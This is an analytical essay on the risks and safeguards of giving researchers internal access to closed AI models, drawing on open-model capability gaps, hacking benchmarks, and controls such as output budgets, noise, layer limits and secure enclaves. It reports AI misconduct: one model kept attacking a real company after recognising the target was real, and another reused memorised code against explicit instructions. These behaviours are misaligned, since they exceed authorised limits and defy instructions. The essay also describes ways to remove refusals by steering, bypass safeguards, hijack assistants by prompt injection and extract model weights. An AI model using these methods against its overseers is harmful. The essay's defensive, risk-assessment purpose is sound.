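Recovering a customer's prompt requires internal values from the model that processed it, but many other hazards don't depend on a particular closed model. Someone who only wants a chatbot without refusals, for example, can use an open-weight model. How much a hostile person gains from access to a closed model therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind it.

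### Six steps for judging added risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* breaks this comparison into six steps. The paper is about releasing weights, but the steps also apply to giving researchers access to a model's internals. For example, they could be used to assess the risk that a criminal steals a researcher's login to a service that allows steering and uses it to get help breaking into software.

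1. Identify the threat, including who the attacker is and how the attack would work. Here, the criminal steers the model until it stops refusing, then asks for an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software.
2. Describe the existing risk. Without the login, the criminal could jailbreak the public service, run an open-weight model or use free hacking tools such as Metasploit.
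3. Describe the existing defences. Output filters, account bans and the victims' own security already stop some attacks.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The best evidence would be a test that compares exploits from the steered model with those from a jailbroken public model and an open one.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. The developer could keep its output filters on during research sessions and cancel the stolen login.
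6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. The answer might assume, for example, that the next open model will be no better at hacking than the last.

The paper checked seven earlier studies of open-model misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Its own preliminary analysis, from February 2024, rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use AI too. It rated the risk from fake sexual images of real people as considerable, because users can tune open image models to depict a specific person. The risk added by internal access could likewise range from almost nothing to a lot, depending on the kind of harm.

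The framework doesn't weigh benefits against risks, and it can't account for threats nobody has thought of. A low marginal risk therefore removes one objection to giving a researcher access, but someone still has to show that the research is worthwhile.

The baseline for added risk has to combine ordinary use of the closed model with full access to the best open one, because an attacker can use whichever works better for each task. Suppose a closed model could complete 60 of 100 harmful tasks with its refusals switched off by steering, and an open model could complete 45 of those 60. If ordinary jailbreaks get the closed model to complete 10 of the remaining 15, steering adds only 5 tasks.

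### What an open model already provides

Switching off a closed model's refusals adds risk only through what that model can do and an open one can't. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), allows a rough estimate of this added risk for hacking. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, in June 2026.

CAISI tested models on ExploitBench, which gives a model known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit. GLM-5.2, which is free to download, scored 21.4%. Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model sold to the public, scored 38.1% with its separate filters switched off. On this test, an attacker who got past those filters would have gained about 17 percentage points over using GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to check its safeguards,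 so an attacker using it wouldn't have needed to tamper with it.

Stolen weights are also less valuable when good open-weight models are available. If open models trail closed ones by four months, a thief who copies a closed model today gets roughly what anyone will be able to download in four months. The thief could still use the model privately during those months and study how the developer built it.

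Open models do less to reduce the risk of distillation. US agencies accuse companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai of copying closed models on an industrial scale, and these four make many of the strongest open-weight models. If the agencies are right, these companies found answers from closed models worth collecting even though they already had excellent weights of their own.

Similar open models do not reduce the risk of leaking private data or trade secrets. No open model contains a closed model's customer conversations, its hidden system prompt or its developer's training methods. A rival can study the internals of one strong model in Z.ai's published weights, but cannot learn from them what Anthropic or OpenAI does differently.

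### How far behind are open models?

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by finding an earlier closed model that performed as well as the best open one, then counting the months between them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this with an index that combines many tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's separate hacking index. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used its own hacking tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The most recent estimate, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses an index of general ability from the company Artificial Analysis.

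| Source | Date | Ability | Open model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | Best open models since January | 4 on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |

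CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 on general ability and with Claude Opus 4.6 on hacking. The table shows the number of months between the models' release dates.

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. The gap was 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, so it narrowed over the following year.

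AISI warns against applying these results to abilities other than hacking. It also says the results don't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

The warning applies especially to biological weapons, for which the table has no estimate. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models it tested, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate. How readily an open model answers is weak evidence of how much risk a closed model with its refusals removed would add.

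Even estimates of general capability are rough. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the 158.2 it gave GPT-5.5, one of the best closed models at the time.

Public tests may also overstate how capable open models are. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% in CAISI's evaluation and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. On CAISI's own private test, in which models translate programs into other programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also notes that private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting may make the gap look larger than it is.

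Memorisation creates a similar problem. The security firm Irregular asked GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, to find flaws planted in open-source code. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, so the model may do worse on unfamiliar software. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so it is unclear how this affects the gap between open and closed models.

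The gap also changes from week to week. Raschka puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3, because no better open model had appeared. He adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released. Outside evaluators often test unreleased models, whose open equivalents are further away than these figures suggest. If the evaluation takes place two months before release, a four-month lag becomes six months.

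Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, reports that tighter US controls on advanced chips and stronger defences against distillation could widen the gap to nine months. This forecast is based largely on press reports, but it complicates the use of open models as a baseline. If Chinese developers have kept up partly by copying closed models, blocking the copying would leave attackers with weaker open models and make access to closed ones more valuable to them.

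### Models restricted for their hacking ability

The 2024 paper gave hacking a low rating on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers. Some developers now try to ensure this by restricting their most capable models. OpenAI limits who can use GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities, and Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. According to the Anthropic report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), those organisations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

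Ordinary customers don't get these abilities, so even text answers from an unrestricted version would give an outsider something new. In CAISI's July evaluation, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, 36 points above GLM-5.2. Opus 4.8's lead over GLM-5.2 was less than half as large. Stealing the weights of a model with these abilities would also be much more serious, since the thief could use them with no filters or monitoring.

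The added risk can shrink quickly. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Selected security partners tested it in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploits.

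Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410, a difference that could easily be chance (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Those techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on.

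Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in describing open weights as dangerous, but its results also make its own restricted model look less exceptional. Other tests put GLM-5.3 further behind the best closed models. Barry estimates a gap of six to seven months, and Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multistage attack scenarios, though this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 may match Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits but not at long attacks on whole networks.

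Mythos Preview's lead over open models in browser exploits lasted about five months. A developer that refuses researchers access to a model because of the model's hacking ability would need to review that decision whenever a stronger open model appears.

### Can a few months matter?

A lead of a few months could still matter because an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to protect against all of them. At GLM-5.3's success rate of 12.2% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is

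1 − (1 − 0.122)^10 ≈ 0.73

At a 13.7% success rate per attempt, Mythos Preview has a 0.77 chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. An attacker with the slightly weaker model can make up nearly all of the difference by trying once or twice more. The attempts aren't fully independent, since ExploitBench covers only 41 flaws and some are probably much easier than others.

But more attempts don't help an attacker if the model can't do the task at all. In another of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of a target program on 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. At a 4% success rate, an attacker who tried 50 such tasks would have about an 87% chance of at least one success. The other two models may still have some ability, since a success rate of up to about 3% could plausibly produce no successes in 100 tasks. Access to a restricted model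 is therefore most dangerous in the months after the model gains an ability that no open model has.

It is unclear whether defenders can use those months. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models, argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. The same article reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against the attack by OpenAI's models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. But Hugging Face is an AI company with the staff to do this, so its experience is weak evidence about hospitals.

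For some attacks, restricting closed models no longer delays attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. According to Kumari, a smaller version of the model combined two known flaws into an exploit for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. An attacker who can do this with a free model gains little from stealing a researcher's login to a closed model.

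Most of the extra risk from a restricted model comes from being able to send it any request and receive the full answer. Researchers don't need either ability to record the model's activations on fixed sentences.

### Do attacks developed on open models carry over?

An open model is a good baseline for attacks on a closed one only if what an attacker learns from the open model also works on the closed one. Methods transfer better than the results they produce. Anyone can learn how to find a refusal direction by practising on an open model, but the direction is a list of numbers specific to that model. An attacker would have to find a new one for a closed model, which requires internal access. Jailbreak strings are an intermediate case, since those built on open models have worked on closed models to varying degrees.

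Poor transfer of attacks from open to closed models isn't much of an obstacle for someone who only wants harmful answers. They can get those answers from the open model, unless the closed model can do something the open one can't.

The comparison with open models fails for attacks on products that use a closed model. Suppose a company's email assistant runs on Claude, and an attacker wants to hide instructions in an email that make the assistant forward private messages. An attack developed on an open model, even a stronger one, would help only if it also worked on Claude. Gradients from Claude could therefore offer real uplift even if Claude were no more capable than a free model.

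It is unclear how much access to gradients would help attackers. In the experiment by Nasr and colleagues, an attack that didn't use gradients worked as well as one that did against a defence of this kind. In CAISI's hijacking tests, publicly known attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2, and an automated search needed more attempts to hijack it than to hijack other open models, but fewer than to hijack the US closed models. Attackers would therefore have more reason to want Claude's gradients if the public versions of closed models became much harder to hijack than open ones.

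### Can researchers use open models instead?

Open models also give honest researchers an alternative. Most of the steering and prompt-recovery experiments described earlier used them. According to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, weights are essential for several kinds of interpretability, security and safety research. AISI says some of its research on model transparency requires them. A downloaded model also stays available, whereas developers regularly retire closed models, which prevents other researchers from repeating an experiment.

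Open models are probably good enough for developing methods and looking for general patterns. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in all 13 open models they tested, so it is reasonable to expect one in other models, though nobody has confirmed this for the leading closed ones.

Open models are much less useful for questions about one closed model's behaviour. During a test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company and carried on after identifying the target as real in its reasoning. Activations from Claude might help explain why, but activations from GLM-5.3 would come from a differently trained model.

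According to Help Net Security, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to reach correct answers. A researcher could download the model and record what happens inside it when it breaks this rule, without anyone's permission. The findings might suggest what to look for in closed models, but researchers would have to check whether they hold there.

Waiting for open models to catch up is also a poor substitute for access to a closed model's internals when the behaviour being studied depends on a new ability. An open model with the same score may appear four months later, but the closed model will have been in use all that time, and its developer may have replaced it. The two models may also work differently despite having the same score.

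The largest open models are also difficult to run. The smaller version of GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, which take up 640 gigabytes at two bytes each. An Nvidia H200, one of the processors CAISI used for its tests, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a laboratory would need five to hold the model, plus storage for any activations it saved. A small university group might find a developer's hosted service more practical than running an open model itself. Open weights also often come without the training data, which researchers need to trace the source of a behaviour.

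If open models are similar enough to closed ones for researchers to use them instead, attackers can use them too, and withholding a closed model's internals mainly protects the developer's secrets and its customers' data. If a closed model is different enough for attackers to gain from its internals, researchers may not be able to study those differences anywhere else. A developer who argues that open models are enough for researchers but not for attackers would have to name something that only attackers need. Skill at writing exploits is a plausible example, because a researcher studying how a model represents honesty could use a version without that skill.

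## Which technical limits reduce what a query can leak?

A developer that hosts a closed model for researchers decides what each request can do and what it returns. Tlaie and Farrell treat this as a problem of information flow, in which only the agreed data should get out, and only to the agreed person. They propose many tools for remote evaluations, from throttled connections to secure hardware, but test none of them. No single limit covers every hazard, because model weights, a system prompt and a harmful answer differ greatly in size and in how an attacker would get them.

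### Running the researcher's code on the developer's servers

An interpretability experiment is often a few lines of code that run in the middle of the model's computation. Researchers can download the activations and run the code themselves, or send the code to the model. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a working system for sending the code. NNsight is free software for writing these experiments, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a research service that runs them on large open-weight models.

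1. The researcher writes the experiment in Python. One example sets three hidden units in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B to 10, which makes the model produce "lie" instead of "truth".
2. NNsight turns the code into a graph, which lists the operations and the points where they connect to the model's computation.
3. NDIF runs those operations alongside the model on its own machines.
4. The service sends back only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

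Running an experiment on the server and returning only summary results can greatly reduce the output. A common experiment copies activations one at a time from one run of the model into another and measures how the answer changes. In a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 that stores each number in 2 bytes, one activation takes about 16 KB. With 32 prompts of 15 tokens each, the researcher would have to download 38,400 activations, or about 630 MB. If the server does the copying and returns only the average effect for each layer and position, the output is 1,200 numbers, or less than 5 KB.

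Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the system for speed and convenience. It was much faster at such experiments than Petals, which sends hidden states to the user's machine and back. They point out that NDIF doesn't offer closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, but say companies could adopt the approach while keeping their weights secret.

NNsight users can save any value, including raw activations, and the NNsight paper describes no cap on how much they save. That is reasonable for open models, since anyone can download the weights. A company serving a closed model would have to add its own limits, including refusing requests to save weights or numbers that reveal them. Casper and colleagues warn that the product of weights and activations may be enough to reconstruct the weights, but they consider sharing a small subset of the weights unlikely to be a serious risk.

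The graph makes such checks easier because it consists of known operations that a server could inspect before running them. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, lets its researchers run arbitrary code, which makes it unsafe for several users to share one copy of the model, according to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues.

Inspection can't catch every leak, because probes that each look ordinary can together return a whole activation. If an activation is (3, 4), a probe with weights (1, 0) returns 3 and a probe with weights (0, 1) returns 4. For an activation of width 8,192, this method takes 8,192 probes. Returning only results therefore doesn't protect the activations unless the service also limits the number of results.

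Remote execution does little harm to planned experiments, but it hinders exploration, when researchers don't yet know which values they want to see. Casper and colleagues describe a partial remedy in which researchers develop their code with full access to a mock version of the model, then submit it to run on the real one.

### An output budget

The simplest limit is a cap on how many bytes can leave the service. At about 16 KB per token, activations at one layer take up about 16 GB for a million tokens and 1 TB for 61 million, the same size as a trillion weights stored in one byte each.

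A cap on total output well below the size of the weights blocks bulk theft, whether the attacker solves equations for the weights or finds a flaw that lets submitted code read them directly. An output of K bits can distinguish at most 2^K possibilities, so an attacker who receives 1 GB, or 8 billion bits, can't single out one set of weights that needs hundreds of billions of bits to describe. The exception is a model that differs only slightly from one the attacker already has, since the attacker needs only the differences.

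How long an upload limit delays a thief depends on the compressed size of the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies how compression makes stolen weights easier to smuggle out, and calls strict upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences. If a thief could compress 1 TB of weights to a tenth of that size, stealing them under a limit of 1 GB a day would take 100 days instead of 1,000.

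Small secrets can easily leak within any data budget large enough for research. The table is based on an assumed budget of 1 GB a day and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so each token of text takes about 17 bits.

| What leaves the service | Size | Share of one day's budget |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights, uncompressed | 1 TB | 1,000 days' worth |
| Enough input–output pairs to solve for one table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights | 268 MB | 27% |
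| 5,000 written answers of 500 tokens, enough to train a copy for one narrow task | 5.3 MB | 0.5% |
| The refusal direction at one layer | 16 KB | Under 0.002% |
| A hidden system prompt of 2,000 tokens | 4 KB | Under 0.001% |
| The model's width | 2 bytes | Almost nothing |

Copying a model's behaviour takes far less data than copying its weights, because a student model can start with abilities of its own and learn from examples. A developer can't prevent imitation or protect a system prompt by lowering the limit on how much data queries can return, since a single useful research result may be larger than the secret.

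The budget would allow many experiments. Training a probe on the last token of 5,000 statements takes 82 MB of activations. But training a sparse autoencoder on a billion tokens would take about 16 TB, far more than the weights. The developer would have to run that training on its own servers and decide whether to release the finished autoencoder.

A research budget also protects little if nobody watches the rest of the traffic. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), companies that run language models often move hundreds of gigabytes in and out of their data centres each day. At 200 GB a day, an attacker controlling the servers could send out 1 TB of weights in five days by hiding pieces of them in ordinary answers. The paper proposes checking whether the model would plausibly have produced the tokens in each answer, which limits how much an attacker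 can hide in them.

### Quotas and logs

A daily limit for each person can still allow a large leak. If 100 researchers can each extract 1 GB a day, someone who controls all their accounts can take 100 GB a day, or 1 TB in ten days. The researchers are unlikely to conspire, but an attacker might find many of their keys on one shared server. A developer therefore also needs a limit for each institution and a lifetime limit for the whole programme, set well below the compressed size of the weights.

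Logs record who asked for what. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers review sessions and look for suspicious patterns in the queries. For instance, a reviewer might notice 8,192 probes that each pick out one number, although no single request looks wrong. Tlaie and Farrell also propose logs that nobody can alter, and slow connections that would make a large theft take longer and be easier to notice.

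Logs help only if someone reads them in time, as Anthropic's late discovery of the January intrusion showed. Logs also let the developer see a researcher's unpublished ideas and an auditor's test questions, and the developer could then train its model to pass the test.

### Features and summary statistics

A service can also return less revealing data than an activation, such as the names and strengths of the active features or a probe's yes-or-no verdict. This hides the model's width and gives an attacker far fewer equations to solve for the weights. By the earlier estimate, the 50 strongest features take up about 2% as much data as the raw activation, so someone copying the model would learn less from each token.

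A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features that add up to approximately the original, so anyone who has the list of active features and their directions can rebuild most of the activation. A developer that wants to hide activations also has to keep the directions private.

Even a short list of features can reveal private information. A researcher who sees that features for "HIV" and "test result" were active in a customer's conversation has learned something the customer didn't mean to share, without recovering any of the text. It is unclear how much of a text someone could reconstruct from labelled features, because the prompt-recovery experiments described earlier used raw activations and embeddings.

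This limit undermines research into the features themselves, because researchers who see only labels can't check whether the labels are right or search for a concept that nobody has labelled. That is a serious loss for safety work, since the features that Korznikov and colleagues found most effective at producing harmful answers had innocuous labels. A developer could restore much of this freedom within the output budget by letting researchers submit their own probes and returning the classifications.

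### Which layers to show

A researcher who can read both the raw inputs and outputs of a linear layer can solve for its weights, as the four-token example showed. A service can avoid this by never returning both for the same layer. For example, it can show the residual stream only after every tenth transformer layer, since the steps in between include attention and other non-linear computations.

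The rule has to cover the embedding table and the last layer. The last layer turns the final hidden state into the full logits, so a service should return only one of the two. The embedding table turns the text a researcher submits into input embeddings, so a service that accepts text should not return those embeddings.

It also has to cover gradients. In the toy network, the gradient of the output with respect to the hidden unit is 2, and the gradients with respect to the inputs are 6 and −2. Dividing the input gradients by the hidden unit's gradient gives 3 and −1, the weights into the hidden unit. In a larger layer, the gradients on the two sides give equations for the weights, as activations do. A service that hid activations but returned gradients everywhere could therefore still leak the weights.

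A good deal of research needs access to only one layer. Tlaie and Farrell list sparse autoencoders and steering vectors among the methods that need information only from particular layers. Methods that trace a behaviour through individual attention heads and small networks need values from many points inside the model, but the server could run those experiments and return only the size of each effect, as in the copying experiment above.

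Limiting how many layers a query can read protects the model's weights but not the prompt text, since Dong and colleagues recovered much of a long prompt from a single layer.

### Rounding and noise

Rounding values or adding noise makes each reading less exact. This interferes most with attacks that need precise numbers, such as solving for the model's weights. It interferes least with training a copy of the model, because training averages over so many examples that random errors mostly cancel out.

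Adding noise to activations can hide small differences between them while barely affecting a probe. Suppose a service adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each of an activation's 8,192 numbers. A probe reads the activation along one direction, and if that direction has length 1, the noise shifts the score by about 1. If true statements score about 5 and false ones about −5, the noise would make the probe misjudge fewer than one in a million. With the same noise, someone trying to tell which of two words produced an activation would choose wrongly about 31% of the time if the words' activations are a distance of 1 apart.

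With these invented distances, noise hides the words and still allows the research. But a probe for something subtle may depend on a difference no larger than the gap between two words, and then noise that hides the words also ruins the probe. The tests of noise described earlier had mixed results, with a better trade-off for embeddings than for activations.

An attacker can also average the noise away. Averaging the answers to 100 repeats of a request cuts the typical error to a tenth. Returning the same noisy answer to identical requests doesn't prevent this, because an activation in a typical language model depends only on the tokens up to its position. A researcher could change the last word of the prompt each time and get fresh noise on every earlier activation. The service would have to compute each activation's noise from the tokens up to its position, so that the same activation always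 comes with the same error.

Differential privacy turns noise into a guarantee about individuals. It suits studies of real users, where the developer returns a count, such as how many conversations triggered a deception probe. An exact count can expose a person if the researcher asks twice. If 31 of 1,000 conversations triggered the probe, and 30 of the same conversations without Anna's did, then Anna's triggered it. Differential privacy requires that, for every possible answer and every person,

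probability of the answer with the person's data ≤ e^ε × probability of the answer without it

and the same with the two sides swapped. A small ε means strong protection. For a count to which each person adds at most 1, a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε. With ε = 0.5, no answer is more than 1.65 times as likely with Anna's conversation as without it, and the typical error is about 3. That is a tenth of a count of 31, but only 0.1% of a count of 3,100, so the method suits large studies better than rare events.

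The guarantee weakens with each question because the values of ε add up. After 20 such counts, the total is 10 and the limit is e^10, or about 22,000, which is too high to guarantee much protection. A service would eventually have to stop answering or add more noise to each answer. Differential privacy also hides only what is particular to one person, so it doesn't protect secrets that don't depend on anyone's data, such as the model's width.

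### Limits on steering

A developer can refuse all write access, which removes the risk from steering but also prevents experiments that test causes.

The service could also cap the strength of each change. In the earlier toy example, the model refused whenever the hidden unit was above 1, and a plainly worded harmful request gave a value of 5. If a researcher can lower the unit by at most 2, it falls to 3 and the model still refuses. But if a jailbreak prompt has already brought the value down to 3, the same steering lowers it to 1 and the model answers. A cap that is safe for ordinary prompts may therefore fail when the researcher combines steering with a jailbreak. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models, where steering had much larger effects when combined with simple jailbreak prompts.

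The developer also cannot rely on the model breaking down before the cap is high enough to be dangerous, since Korznikov and colleagues got harmful answers from a model that still worked almost normally. The other two checks, a list of forbidden features and removing any overlap with refusal, mainly prevent accidents.

A service could allow any steering but return only measurements, such as how much the probability of "yes" changed. A researcher who switches off the model's refusals would then not receive any harmful answers. This limit would suit most tests of cause and effect, but not studies that depend on reading what the model writes.

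Limits on how researchers can change a model's activations can also protect its weights. For example, a service could let researchers add a direction to the residual stream but not replace a single component's input and read the result. This would block Hasan and Vassilev's method for recovering part of a transformer.

### Output filters

Keeping the public service's filters on during research sessions limits what anyone can get from steering, a jailbreak or a stolen login. This safeguard has the most direct evidence. Anthropic's classifiers resisted nearly all human attackers, but UK AISI's automated search later got past them.

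The filter has to cover everything the service returns. Logits show which tokens the model was about to write, so a researcher who receives them can read an answer even when the filter has blocked its text. When the filter blocks an answer, the service should withhold its logits and activations along with its text.

Filters can interfere with safety research. Charnock and colleagues note that safeguards can hide how capable a model is, so evaluators who test for dangerous abilities often need the filters off. Interpretability researchers who study refusals have to send harmful requests, which an input filter would block. The developer could switch off the input filter for them but keep the model from writing an answer. Arditi and colleagues used activations that the model computes while reading a request to find a direction that controls refusal, so finding it doesn't require an answer. Confirming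 what the direction does would still require some output.

### Secure enclaves and remote attestation

These limits require both sides to trust the machine that enforces them. A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, reduces the need for that trust. It is a protected part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that the computer's operators can't read or change what happens inside.

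Remote attestation lets someone check from a distance what software an enclave is running. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the software changes. It then signs the hash with a key that only the chip holds. The person checking compares the hash with the one they expect and uses the manufacturer's public key to check the signature.

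*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses an enclave to test a model when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The enclave creates an encryption key and proves that the key came from the agreed software. The developer encrypts the weights for the enclave, and the auditor encrypts the test code and questions. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases one overall score and a signed statement linking that score to the hashes of the model, code and data.

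- The developer knows that only the agreed software receives the weights.
- The auditor knows that the developer can't read the questions in advance, and that the score came from the model with that hash.
- Users can check that they are talking to the tested model, if the developer also serves them from an enclave.

An enclave runs the agreed code even if that code leaks information. If the test returned raw activations from both sides of a linear layer, the attestation would confirm that the enclave had sent them. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that users might still extract parts of the model by prompting it. Their design also requires everyone to trust the hardware maker, in their case Amazon.

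The prototype was slow. It ran Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits, on CPUs alone, and answered 500 prompts from each of three tests.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, ordinary processor | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, ordinary processor | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

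At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives a figure of 21.7 times, but that matches the run without an enclave. Most of the cost came from not using a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on suitable GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as normal.

Newer GPUs have built-in protection, with much smaller slowdowns in tests. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a 4–8% loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of 1–3% on the newer B200 with careful settings, but 30–40% with standard ones. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so an independent test would be useful.

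The overhead for interpretability research may be higher than these averages suggest, because many experiments use short prompts and move a lot of activations. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the overhead on Nvidia's H200 is high for short inputs and small batches, because moving data in and out of the protected GPU takes up more of the time. Tlaie and Farrell doubted in 2025 whether enclaves could handle models with billions of weights. *Confidential LLM Inference* ran a model with 70 billion weights in enclaves on ordinary processors, but these tests don't cover interpretability work on a frontier model.

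Enclaves have also failed under physical attack. The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers behind the TEE.fail attack read a server's memory traffic with a device that cost under $1,000. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, including keys that sign attestations, and showed that an attacker could use them to get around Nvidia's GPU protection. According to AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), the company plans no fix because its technology isn't meant to stop physical attacks. Schnabl and colleagues had counted on encrypted memory to keep such attackers out, though their prototype used Amazon's enclaves.

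The attack matters most to the party that doesn't control the site where the enclave runs. A researcher who works remotely can't attach a device to the developer's server, so the attack doesn't make the developer's weights any less safe from that researcher. But a developer that sends its weights to an enclave at an evaluator's office could be sending them to a forged one. If the enclave stays with the developer, the evaluator has to trust the developer not to attack its own hardware to read the test questions.

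Mathematical methods could in principle replace trust in hardware. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without decrypting it, but Tlaie and Farrell say it is far from ready for modern language models. Zero-knowledge proofs could let a developer prove that a model achieved a stated score without revealing the model. Schnabl and colleagues describe one such system as orders of magnitude slower than their own.

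### Which safeguard works against which hazard

In the table, "tested" means someone has measured how well the safeguard works against the hazard, and "argued" means a calculation or the safeguard's design supports it. "Untested" means the benefit is plausible but has neither kind of support. A dash means the safeguard does little or nothing about the hazard.

| Safeguard | Theft of weights | Copying of abilities | Leaks of private text | Harmful answers |
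|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning only the results of the researcher's code | Argued | Argued | Argued | – |
| Output budget | Argued | – | – | – |
| Quotas and logs | Argued | Argued, mainly by slowing it | – | Argued, if someone reads the logs |
| Features instead of activations | Argued | Argued | Untested | – |
| Showing one side of each linear layer | Argued | – | – | – |
| Rounding and noise | Argued | – | Tested, with mixed results | – |
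| Differential privacy for counts | – | – | Argued, with a proof | – |
| Limits on steering | Argued, for one method | – | – | Tested, better against accidents than attacks |
| Output filters | – | – | – | Tested, strong but beatable |
| Secure enclaves | Tested, but some fail under physical attack | – | Argued, for the auditor's questions | – |

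## What do vetting, contracts and on-site work add?

A server can limit how much data a researcher downloads, but it can't stop them from telling a rival how many layers a model has. Developers therefore also check applicants' backgrounds, ask them to sign contracts, and sometimes require them to work on company machines in company offices.

### RUSI's list of controls

Hurel and colleagues sort security measures into three groups. Technical controls work through hardware or software, procedural controls are routines that staff follow, and contractual controls are legally binding promises. The table gives examples for each risk.

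| Risk | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Secure enclaves, systems that block exports | Staff screening, session logs | Duty to destroy data afterwards |
| Capability reconstruction | Access only to what the evaluation needs | Need-to-know approval, review of query patterns | Non-compete clauses |
| Jailbreak | Isolated fine-tuning | Time-limited testing | Agreements on responsible disclosure |
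| Weaponisation | Access tiers based on clearance or scope | Vetting | Duty to report dangerous abilities within a set number of hours, legal protection for good-faith research |
| Accidental exposure | Tools that detect data leaks | Security training | Duty to report incidents |
| Credential compromise | Multifactor login, hardware keys | Monitoring for unusual activity | Security assessment before access, duty to report breaches |
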